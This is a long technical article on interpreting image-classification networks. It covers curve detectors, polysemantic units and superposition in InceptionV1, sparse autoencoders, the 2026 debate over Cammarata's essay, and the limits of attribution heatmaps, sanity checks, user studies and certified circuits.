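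Olah and colleagues checked in seven ways that the units detect curves. Feature visualisation reliably produced curves, and the ImageNet images that activated the units most strongly also contained them. Drawn curves activated the units only near the expected angle, and straight lines and sharp corners did not activate them strongly. When a photograph was rotated, one unit gradually stopped responding and the next in the family began to respond. The other three checks used the weights. The circuit can be read as a procedure for detecting curves, and units in later layers use the curve detectors to detect things that contain curves, such as circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set all the weights by hand from their description of the circuit, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals.

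The last check is especially strong, because a wrong or incomplete description would be unlikely to produce a working detector. But the original units have many smaller weights that Olah and colleagues did not understand, and the tests cannot exclude a rare second use. *Curve Detectors*, a later article in the same series, reports that the units have no meaningful second function. Edges and angles activate them weakly, as expected from this way of detecting curves.

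A less intuitive family of units responds to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. These units puzzled Olah and colleagues until they realised that such a contrast often marks the boundary between an object and a blurred background. Network Dissection could not have found this concept because nobody had listed it in advance.

### A unit for cats and cars

Other units were hard to explain. The most famous is number 55 in layer 4e, usually written 4e:55, which responded most strongly to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether these might share some visual property, but rejected the idea because the feature visualisations showed cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". They called such units polysemantic.

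Polysemantic units are a serious problem for reading circuits. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. A large positive weight could mean that cat faces are evidence for dogs' heads, that car fronts are evidence for lorries, or something else, and changing the weight changes all 25 connections at once. Training might have increased the weight because only one of them was useful.

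In one circuit that Olah and colleagues described, a clear car detector in one layer seemed to pass its information to several units in the next layer that mainly detected dogs. They called this superposition and thought it let the network store more features than it had units.

### Storing six features in four units

A made-up layer of four units shows how this could work. It stores six features, and each feature activates a different pair of units.

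| Feature in the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car front | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bicycle wheel | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Bird's wing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Door | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaf | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every unit is polysemantic. Unit 1 responds to cat faces, car fronts and bicycle wheels, and studying it alone will not reveal anything they have in common. The next layer can still recover each feature. For the cat face it computes

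cat face = ReLU(unit 1 + unit 2 − 1)

which gives 1 for a cat face and 0 for any of the other five features on its own. Trouble starts when two features occur together. A cat face and a leaf activate all four units, and the next layer then detects all six features. If each feature appears independently in 1 per cent of images, though, two or more occur together in only about one image in 700. The network gains two extra features at the price of rare errors.

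Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that training can find such arrangements by itself. They trained small networks to compress a list of feature values into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. The networks kept only the most useful features, one per dimension, when features were common, but kept more features than there were dimensions when features were rare. For example, a network with two dimensions represented five features as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so reading one feature also picks up 31 per cent of its neighbour (the cosine of 72 degrees). A ReLU with a suitable threshold removes most of this interference.

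The ReLU is essential. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an even smaller example, with two features stored in one number. One feature can make the number positive and the other negative. As the features become rarer, a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly, whereas a plain weighted sum always leaves at least half of each feature's variation unexplained.

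Shi and colleagues also distinguish superposition from polysemantic units, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a layer stores two features in two units, one along the direction (1, 1) and the other along (1, −1). Both units respond to both features, so both are polysemantic, but the directions are at right angles, so the features do not interfere. The layer has enough dimensions for both features, and a rotation would separate them. A unit like 4e:55 is therefore not enough to prove superposition. Proving it would also require finding overlapping directions and showing that the features can be read back out.

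### Unmixing the units with a sparse autoencoder

If superposition is the cause, the features might be recoverable by a method that looks for directions instead of units. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It turns the activations a of a layer into a longer list of numbers, called latents, and then tries to rebuild a from them:

```
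latents:          z = ReLU(E·a + c)
reconstruction:   a′ = D·z + d
loss:             |a − a′|² + λ × (sum of the latents)
```

E and D are tables of weights, and c and d are lists of constants. The last term of the loss penalises using many latents at once, which favours giving each common pattern its own latent. For the four-unit layer above, a perfect autoencoder would have six latents, one for each feature, each computed with the same kind of formula that recovers the cat face. A k-sparse autoencoder omits the penalty and instead keeps the k largest latents, setting the others to zero.

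The first autoencoders for InceptionV1, which covered its early layers, revealed extra curve detectors at angles that no single unit detected well. They also split some polysemantic units into parts with clearer meanings. These results were encouraging because the curve family was already well understood and the new detectors filled gaps in it.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, moved on to layers 4a to 4e, the group that contains the cat-and-car unit, to study how the parallel branches divide the work. In each of the five layers, he found latents of a similar kind concentrated in the branch with 5×5 filters and others in a branch with 1×1 filters, and this division seemed consistent across layers. This is some evidence of order in layers where the units look mixed, but it consists of examples and does not show how much of each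 layer people can now understand.

K-means clustering is a simpler alternative to sparse autoencoders. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used it to group images by their activations and took the centre of each group as a direction. They measured how similar the five images that most activated each direction were to one another. In an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the clustering directions scored better than both the layer's 256 units and a sparse autoencoder. Surprisingly, the gain was as large for the units that looked clearest as for those that looked least clear. The test somewhat favours clustering, because clustering already groups images with similar activations.

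It is harder to show that the network itself uses what these methods recover. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values did almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare this kind of failure to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations. Because the standard analysis they used did not correct for the number of places tested, it found parts of the fish's brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs. Sparse autoencoders and several other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. An explanation of a trained network therefore means little until it has been compared with what the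 same method produces on an untrained one.

### The same unit as a detector of V shapes

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the original account of 4e:55, withdrew it. He was by then at the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis, he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He says that the network's architecture made its late layers overflow, and that weak tools made these layers look more muddled than they were.

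Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese technology press account of the essay, reports that Cammarata's team adjusted the restrictions on gradient ascent so that the image activated the network much as real photographs do. They also examined what lowers the activation of unit 4e:55, which the earlier work had largely ignored. The unit now appeared to detect V shapes. Its activation rose for the pointed face of a fox, a jet of flame, the front of a car and the spray from a fireboat, and fell for round faces, balls and wheels. On this account, the cats' whiskers in the old pictures were a by-product of gradient ascent, which easily drifts towards cats and dogs because ImageNet contains so many of them.

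The new description has an advantage over "cat faces and car fronts" because it makes predictions that the old one does not. Flames should activate the unit, and a round-faced cat should activate it less than a fox does. Leiphone's examples agree with these predictions, but the team found them while exploring the unit, and almost any set of pictures shares some shape if one looks long enough. None of the examples is a cat's leg, the third item on the 2020 list. The checks that Olah and colleagues applied to curve detectors would be a better test, especially drawn V shapes at many angles and hand-written weights.

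Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that first suggested superposition. If the network had stored the car feature across dog units, some later unit would have to recover it from that combination, and he reports that none does. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog units respond to any left-right symmetrical object that directly faces the camera, and they pass this information to separate circuits for cars and for dogs. Cammarata adds that the 2020 circuit was the only one of its kind he ever saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second. This is a serious objection to *Zoom In*'s account of InceptionV1, but it does not affect the mathematics of superposition or the finding that the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues store extra features.

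Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" instead of arbitrary mixing. A unit begins by detecting one thing, then extends to related things, and then to things related to those. In Leiphone's example, a unit for fields of yellow rapeseed flowers extends to other yellow things, to round things and to dogs in fields, and eventually to broccoli. Someone who saw only the rapeseed and the broccoli would call the unit polysemantic. Each step makes sense, but the explanation now includes the unit's history, which an engineer would need training checkpoints to find. It also helps less with prediction, since knowing that a unit extends to related things does not tell anyone which one comes next.

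### Retrained networks and a layer cut to ten units

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the units in its last layer. Cammarata trained new versions with later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping the network's size and training images the same. He reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's units in these versions are "easily interpretable". Networks over a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly legible. Smaller ones had more general units, such as a single unit for cars, while larger ones had separate units for many kinds of car.

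The essay's opening summary gives the 99–100 per cent figure without saying who rated the units or what counted as passing, so it is the judgment of Cammarata and his collaborators. He warns against taking such scores as precise, because the result depends on how weak an activation one tries to explain and on what counts as "one thing". Anyone who accepts "yellow or round things, and what is found near them" as one thing will find far more units legible. Readers can browse the network and judge for themselves, which most earlier claims of this kind did not allow.

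Leiphone also describes a direct test of superposition. Layer 3b of InceptionV1 has 480 units, and no shortcut connection lets information bypass it. Cammarata cut the layer to 10 units and retrained the network from scratch. If a shortage of units causes arbitrary mixing, these ten should have been heavily mixed, but all of them were interpretable and covered a broader range of features. One unit for curves and loops replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two units for circles replaced a larger group.

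This is good evidence against the idea that any shortage of units produces units that respond to mixtures such as cat faces and car fronts, but it is weaker evidence about rare features. In the toy networks, superposition appeared only when features seldom occurred together, and common features did not share dimensions. Curves and edges appear in nearly every photograph, so under the theory of Elhage and colleagues, a layer that detects them should have little superposition. Reducing the number of units in a late layer, where units detect things as uncommon as fireboats, would be a harder test.

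Leiphone also reports that the latents of sparse autoencoders responded to a range of images several times broader than the original units did. If that holds up, the autoencoders added to the confusion they were meant to remove. The finding would conflict with the earlier results on curve detectors, although both could be right if autoencoders help in some layers and not in others.

### Reactions to the essay

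Other researchers disagreed about how much had changed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises their replies, as reported by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a top model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it was still an open question how much combinations of units matter.

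Hilton's figure and Cammarata's measure different things. A person can know what nearly every unit responds to without being able to follow how thousands of them combine into an answer. For a convolutional network, the hand-written curve detectors come closest to explaining both the units and how they combine, but they cover only one family of units in one early layer.

Most of the dispute has since moved to language models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used short descriptions of neurons to predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a given passage rather than to random text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. On the other side, *LLMs are not already clean, part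 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that larger models need more neurons for each piece of text, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest.

### Can people predict what a unit will respond to?

It is hard to tell by looking at a unit whether it detects only one thing. It is easier to test whether people who have studied the unit can predict its response to a new image. Judy Borowski and colleagues introduced such a test in 2020, using InceptionV1. They showed people images that strongly activated a unit and images that did not, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. Guessing would be right half the time. People who had seen real photographs were right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for those who had seen feature visualisations, which are images made specially to explain a unit.

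Roland Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on a much larger scale in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), with 767 units from nine networks and more than 130,000 answers. According to Klindt and colleagues, each person saw nine images that activated the unit most and nine that activated it least before choosing between the two new images. None of the newer networks was easier to predict than InceptionV1, and the most recent ones seemed harder.

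This doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's claim that newer architectures made networks more legible, because the tests measure different things. People in Zimmermann's experiment had 18 pictures and no access to the weights, the weaker activations or the unit's history, whereas Cammarata's team could examine a unit for as long as they liked. A person can also pass Zimmermann's test without finding a single meaning for the unit, even if it has none. For example, anyone who saw cat faces and car fronts among the nine examples would choose a new picture of a car over one of a lake. The 2020 and 2026 accounts of 4e:55 would both lead to that correct answer. Distinguishing between them would require pictures on which they disagree, such as round-faced cats and jets of flame.

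The two new photographs also came from the extremes of the unit's range. Klindt and colleagues had a program take the test in place of people, and its accuracy fell when the images were less extreme, both for single units and for directions found by clustering. A good score at the extremes therefore does not show that anyone could predict the ordinary activations that make up most of what the next layer receives. The program chose whichever photograph another trained network rated as more similar to the examples, and its choices agreed reasonably well with people's only in the early layers of a ResNet-50.

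In *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), Zimmermann and colleagues later applied an automatic score of this kind to more than 70 million units in 835 vision networks. More accurate networks tended to have less predictable units, and the same trade-off appeared within individual networks during training. According to Leiphone, Cammarata instead expects better networks to be easier to interpret. Running the automatic score on his retrained networks would show whether they are exceptions or whether the score measures something different from what he means by "legible".

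A more basic problem, which affects both accounts of 4e:55, is that feature visualisation can be manipulated. Robert Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) by adding a circuit to a network. Images made by gradient ascent look quite unlike photographs, so a few added units can be trained to tell them apart. When the input is a photograph, the original unit responds as before, and the network's behaviour stays essentially the same. When it is synthetic, the circuit switches to a response the researchers have chosen, so feature visualisation produces whatever picture they like.

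Geirhos and colleagues also found that unaltered networks, including InceptionV1, process visualisations quite differently from photographs through many of their layers, though nobody suggests that ordinary training creates such a circuit. Two images can activate the same late unit through different earlier computations, so a visualisation that activates it in an unusual way is poor evidence of how photographs do. Cammarata's adjusted method, which keeps the synthetic image close to the activations of real photographs, is a sensible response. Researchers could check it by comparing the activations layer by layer, as Geirhos and colleagues did, before relying on the V shapes it produces.

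## Explaining a single classification

Knowing what each unit detects is not enough to explain why a network labelled a particular photograph "fireboat". Most methods for explaining a single classification produce a heatmap, which marks the parts of the image that mattered for the label. A smaller group looks for a part of the network that can produce the label on its own.

### Three kinds of heatmap

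The simplest heatmap is the input gradient. As in feature visualisation, backpropagation continues past the first layer to the pixels, but here the program leaves the image unchanged and just displays the result. For pixel x_i and class score s,

input gradient = ∂s/∂x_i

The gradient gives the effect of making a pixel slightly brighter, which can differ greatly from what the pixel contributed. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is entirely responsible for the output.

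Their alternative, integrated gradients, compares the image with a baseline image b, usually a black one, and averages the gradient along the straight line from b to x:

integrated gradient = (x_i − b_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂s/∂x_i at the image b + t(x − b) dt

In the example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. In general, the values for all the pixels add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's, a property called completeness. Programs approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

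Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 for both. Integrated gradients attribute the entire output to the first input, while the Shapley value, a rule from economics for sharing costs, attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. SHAP, another widely used method, approximates the Shapley value.

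Grad-CAM, which Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, goes back only as far as the last convolutional layer. It gives each feature map A_k a weight and adds the weighted maps together:

```
weight of unit k:    α_k = average over all positions of ∂s/∂A_k(r, c)
heatmap:             M(r, c) = ReLU( sum over k of α_k × A_k(r, c) )
```

The last feature maps in ResNet-50 have only 7×7 positions, so the program has to enlarge the Grad-CAM heatmap to lay it over the photograph. The heatmap can show where a dog's head is, but it is too coarse to pick out the whiskers.

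For the image with a bright left column, which the small network gives a score of 0.3, the methods produce these maps:

```
input gradient            integrated gradients      Grad-CAM

0.025  -0.125  0          0.025  0  0               0.15  0
0.150  -0.250  0          0.150  0  0               0.15  0
0.125  -0.125  0          0.125  0  0
```

Grad-CAM weights filter A by 0.25 and filter B by −0.25, because these are the amounts by which the score changes per unit of activation at any position. At both left-hand positions, filter A's activation is 1 and filter B's is 0.4, so the map's value is 0.25×1 − 0.25×0.4 = 0.15. Both filters give 0 at the right-hand positions, so the map is 0 there.

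This map correctly shows that the evidence for "vertical" lies on the left, but it does not show that filter B counted against the label there. A network with no filter B and an output weight of 0.6 for filter A would produce the same map. For the top row, where only filter B responds, the weighted sum is negative, so ReLU turns it into zero and the map is blank.

Integrated gradients show a little more of filter B's effect, giving the top-left pixel only 0.025 because filter B cancels most of what that pixel contributes through filter A. They give every dark pixel zero, because it has the same value in the image and in the black baseline. But the darkness of the middle column is part of the reason for the label, since filter A responds to a bright pixel beside a dark one. The input gradient does show this, with negative values in the middle column, but it overestimates the effect. It predicts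 that brightening the whole column would lower the score by 0.5, but the score falls by only 0.2 because filter A then detects a new edge one position further right.

### Randomising the weights

A heatmap can look convincing yet depend little on the network. An edge detector, which involves no training, turns a photograph of a bird into an outline that resembles many published heatmaps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) therefore tested whether heatmaps change when the network loses what it has learned.

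"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" replaced the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random numbers, starting at the output and working back through 17 blocks of layers. At each stage, it compared the new heatmaps with the originals. It repeated the test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures.

| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
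|---|---|
| Input gradient | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Outline of the object remains, but the signs become unrelated to the original ones |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change |

Guided backpropagation differs from the input gradient only in that it also sets negative errors to zero whenever the error passes back through a ReLU. In the small network, this removes filter B from the map. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the resulting map by a Grad-CAM map.

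Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they fitted more than 95 per cent of the training images, which Zhang and colleagues had shown to be possible. The input gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for its class, although this network had learned labels unrelated to the digit's shape.

A network with one convolutional layer helps explain the outlines. Its input gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby positions the ReLU lets through. In a uniform area of the image, this pattern stays the same, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient, even if the filter's weights are random.

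### Objections to the randomisation test

Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, objected to an earlier version of the test, published as *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), because it ignored whether a pixel's value in the map was positive or negative. About 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and with a black baseline they get zero from any network, so any two maps agree on most pixels. When they kept the signs, in *A Note about* (2018), the correlation between the maps before and after randomisation fell to 0. When they removed the signs but counted only the bright pixels, it fell to about 0.4, roughly the value they got by multiplying the digits by random numbers. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also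 found a rank correlation near zero for an Inception network once the last layer was random.

These figures show that integrated gradients does depend on the network's weights. In practice, though, a person may still see a digit in the map of a randomised network and take it for an explanation.

Another objection is that when a photograph contains a single centred object, the correct heatmap may look like that object, and an untrained network may produce something similar. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore made images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. In one task, they placed a photograph from one group of classes, such as an espresso, beside one from another group, such as a baboon. They trained a ResNet-18 to name the object from the first group, which it did with about 77 per cent accuracy. In their examples,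 guided backpropagation marked only the espresso in the trained network but both photographs in a network with random weights. The method can evidently depend on the weights, at least when the task forces the network to ignore a conspicuous object.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) criticises the test by showing that useless maps pass it. Two maps of random noise are uncorrelated, so they get nearly the best possible score on SSIM, one of the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. The input gradient of a deep network is also very noisy, which may be part of why it did so well on the test. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of the image to see which ones the network's output depended on, guided backpropagation identified those parts much better than the input gradient did.

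They also argue that a good map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, no upper layer can make the score depend on it. In the small network, for example, the input gradient for the left column is zero at the right-hand pixels whatever the output weights are. In a ResNet-34, shortcut connections also carry the signal around a randomised layer, and the scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores.

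That argument applies only while some trained layers remain. It does not explain why the guided backpropagation maps hardly changed after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised every layer. Yona and Greenfeld's account, that the object was the obvious thing to mark, might explain this. Still, for an ordinary photograph of one object, such a map gives very little information about what a particular network has learned. Users therefore have good reason to reject a heatmap that fails the test on images like those they care about, but a pass is weak evidence in its favour, and designers can aim for one. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) altered gradient × input to compare the gradients of all the classes, and the altered method passed.

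Researchers still use the test, often with changes that respond to these objections. The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) describes a version that averages each map over several noisy copies of the image. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) randomised whole networks for 100 ImageNet photographs and found that the maps from before and after randomisation overlapped in only 4 per cent of the area that either marked. Their correlation was still 0.28, so some image structure survived. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), one method's maps for VGG16 had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after randomisation of the last three layers.

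### An impossibility theorem

A heatmap may depend on the weights and still not give users the information they want. Users usually take a strongly marked pixel to mean that changing it would change the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for an important group of methods, this conclusion can be no better than a guess.

The theorem covers methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness is defined here relative to the average score over a set of baseline images. Linearity means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel, each pixel's value must be the one it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The input gradient lacks completeness, as does Grad-CAM, which discards negative sums.

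There are also two assumptions about the setting:

- Pixel values can vary in an interval around the current one, and the baseline puts some weight outside the part of that interval the user cares about. A black baseline and a fairly bright pixel meet this condition.
- The networks under consideration can follow any behaviour the user wants to test near the current value, and simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this.

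A network with a single pixel as input is enough to illustrate the idea of the proof. Suppose the pixel's brightness is 0.5 and the baseline is 0. The table gives the scores of three possible networks, which change linearly between the listed values.

| Network | Score at 0 | At 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 | Attribution at 0.5 | Effect of brightening the pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Score rises |
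| Q | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Score falls |
| R | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No change |

With only one pixel, completeness forces its attribution to be 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 in all three networks. A user therefore cannot tell from the attribution whether brightening the pixel would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Linearity reduces the case of more pixels to the one-pixel case. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behaviour near the image and any attribution, some network has both, because one can adjust the network's behaviour far from the image to produce that attribution.

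They state the result in terms of a test that uses only the attribution to decide between two behaviours. Its specificity is its worst chance of being right about a network with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is its worst chance for the second. The theorem says

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no such test can do better. This limit applies to the worst case. Training might produce mostly networks like P, and the attribution would then be informative in practice.

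To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and computed heatmaps for 20 test images. They picked ten pixels at random and varied each one by up to 10 per cent of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than chance at showing whether raising or lowering a pixel's value increased the score, or whether the pixel mattered much at all. Three simpler methods that the theorem does not cover, the input gradient and two related ones, also did little better than chance, though they often did well on tables of data with about ten inputs.

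The image experiment is a harsh test, since people don't read heatmaps one pixel at a time. The theorem extends to groups of pixels, but the experiment does not show how well heatmaps identify important regions. Other work supports using regions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features fail even for some very simple functions when features are correlated, and that scores for groups of features can avoid the problem. *Explaining with trees* (Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman) divides the image into nested regions and scores those, partly because integrated gradients produce noisy maps.

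Correlated features also make it hard to explain different networks consistently. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a machine-checked argument in Lean, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful to each network, stable across equally good networks, and complete. Averaging over many networks makes the ranking stable, but the average may not describe the one network whose label a user wants explained.

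Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead asking a precise question and running the network many times. Suppose someone wants to know whether a ten-pixel watermark matters, meaning that changing its pixels by 5 per cent can move the output by more than 1 per cent. If the output can't change faster than the pixels do, about 20,000 runs will detect such an effect more than 90 per cent of the time and never give a false alarm. Pomerleau took the same approach in his tests with the road in different positions. The method only works if someone already suspects the watermark.

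### What people can do with heatmaps

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether heatmaps help people catch a network's mistakes. The 320 participants, all members of the public, saw photographs with a ResNet-34's top label and its confidence, and judged whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best preserve the class's score. Others saw the three most similar training images with the same label. Another group saw a map from a program that finds the most conspicuous object in a photograph without access to the classifier.

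| What participants saw besides the label | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Heatmaps made almost no difference to people's accuracy on ImageNet, and one heatmap method, Extremal Perturbation, made people worse at judging dog breeds. A third of the images in the pool had correct labels, a third were unaltered images with wrong labels, and a third had wrong labels because the researchers had altered the pixels to fool the network. If participants saw all three kinds equally often, someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67 per cent, which is higher than any group's score on the dog images.

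The results look better for unaltered photographs. With easy and hard cases weighted by how often they occur in ImageNet, a program that accepted labels with a confidence of at least 0.55 was right 80.8 per cent of the time, people shown confidence scores 84.8 per cent, and the best heatmap group 88.8 per cent. But people shown a map of conspicuous objects, which contained no information about the network, also beat the program by at least six percentage points. Some of the heatmaps' benefit may therefore come from directing people's eyes to the object, which helps them name it themselves.

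Researchers often evaluate heatmaps by checking whether the brightest point falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Nguyen and colleagues found that this score and two similar ones poorly predicted how well people performed with the maps. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports that larger networks do not reliably score better on such measures. A heatmap that misses the object may still be accurate if the network uses the background to classify the image.

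Sunnie Kim and colleagues found a similar difficulty in *HIVE* (2022), a set of studies with nearly 1,000 participants. They tested Grad-CAM and three kinds of network designed to be easier to interpret. The explanations made people more likely to trust a label, even a wrong one, and did not reliably help them tell right labels from wrong ones.

Heatmaps sometimes help people predict a network's answers. Julien Colin and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), showed participants a network's answers, with or without heatmaps, and then asked them to guess its answers on new images. The heatmaps helped with a network that told huskies from wolves partly by the background, and with one that identified leaves. They did not help people predict the mistakes of an ImageNet classifier. The location of the highlighted regions was informative in the first two tasks, but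 when a network confuses two kinds of fox, a map centred on the fox doesn't show which property of the fox caused the error.

In *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation* (2022), Julius Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in training images and tested whether explanations would reveal them to someone who did not know what to look for. Heatmaps, rankings of training images and a method based on labelled concepts were all ineffective, especially for shortcuts such as a blurred background, which has no particular place for a heatmap to mark. Heatmaps also sometimes pointed to a planted shortcut in networks that did not use it.

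### Pixels and units that are enough for a label

A program can search for a small set of pixels that is sufficient for the label, instead of scoring every pixel. *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) trains a small network for each photograph to produce a mask of zeros and ones. The training rewards masks that keep the label and the activations close to the originals, and penalises masks that are large or ragged. It also fills the hidden pixels with random noise and rewards masks that still preserve the label.

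The masked image then goes through the classifier. In each layer, the program keeps the units with the strongest activations and connects them into a circuit for that image, scoring each connection by the size of the weights and activations. For a photograph of an Entlebucher, a breed of dog, a mask with about 5 per cent of the pixels raised a ResNet-18's confidence from 0.26 to 0.53.

Suhail and colleagues call their explanations "guaranteed to replicate the model's behavior". Anyone can check this for the masked image by running the network once. But the training procedure only encourages replication, through a weighted sum of penalties, and testing a few samples of noise cannot show that the label stays the same on every possible background. The claim about the circuit has even less support, because the procedure selects units because they are strongly active and never switches off the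 others to see whether the label stays the same.

The small network shows why a sufficient set of pixels can be a poor explanation. If everything else is dark, any one of the three bright pixels in the left column is enough for "vertical", with probabilities of 0.506, 0.537 and 0.531 from top to bottom. This gives three equally small explanations, none of which contains a line. Whether a set is sufficient also depends on what fills the rest of the image. If everything else may be bright, even the whole column is not enough, because an entirely bright image scores −0.4.

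The masks in *EXP-CAM* also depend on the penalties, which were set separately for different photographs. A heavy penalty on size gave a small distinctive patch, and removing that penalty gave an outline of the whole object. The method ran on a transformer and several convolutional networks, including ResNet-18, MobileNet and ConvNeXt, but the evidence is mainly examples. In one, the mask included a dog's leash, which could help someone checking for shortcuts.

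In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) offer a guarantee for circuits that describe a class instead of a single image. They start with an existing method, which takes a set of photographs of, say, crocodiles and keeps the units in each block that score highest on them. Changing a few photographs can change which units the method keeps, so they run it on 1,000 random subsets, leaving out each photograph with a probability of 0.6. The certified circuit contains only units that the method selects in more than 95 per cent of such subsets, allowing for sampling error.

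With probability p of leaving out a photograph and a required share τ, the membership of these units cannot change if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r photographs, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95 this is 1.17, so r is 1. With 99.9 per cent confidence, the decision about each certified unit would stay the same if any one photograph were changed. Other settings allow more changes. The theorem does not establish whether the circuit gives the right label or what its units detect.

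Anani and colleagues tested sufficiency separately by setting all the other units to zero. They used two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, as well as a vision transformer and a language model. The results for ResNet-101 use the best size for each kind of circuit.

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
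| ImageNet-C (blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV (unusual poses, settings and weather) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
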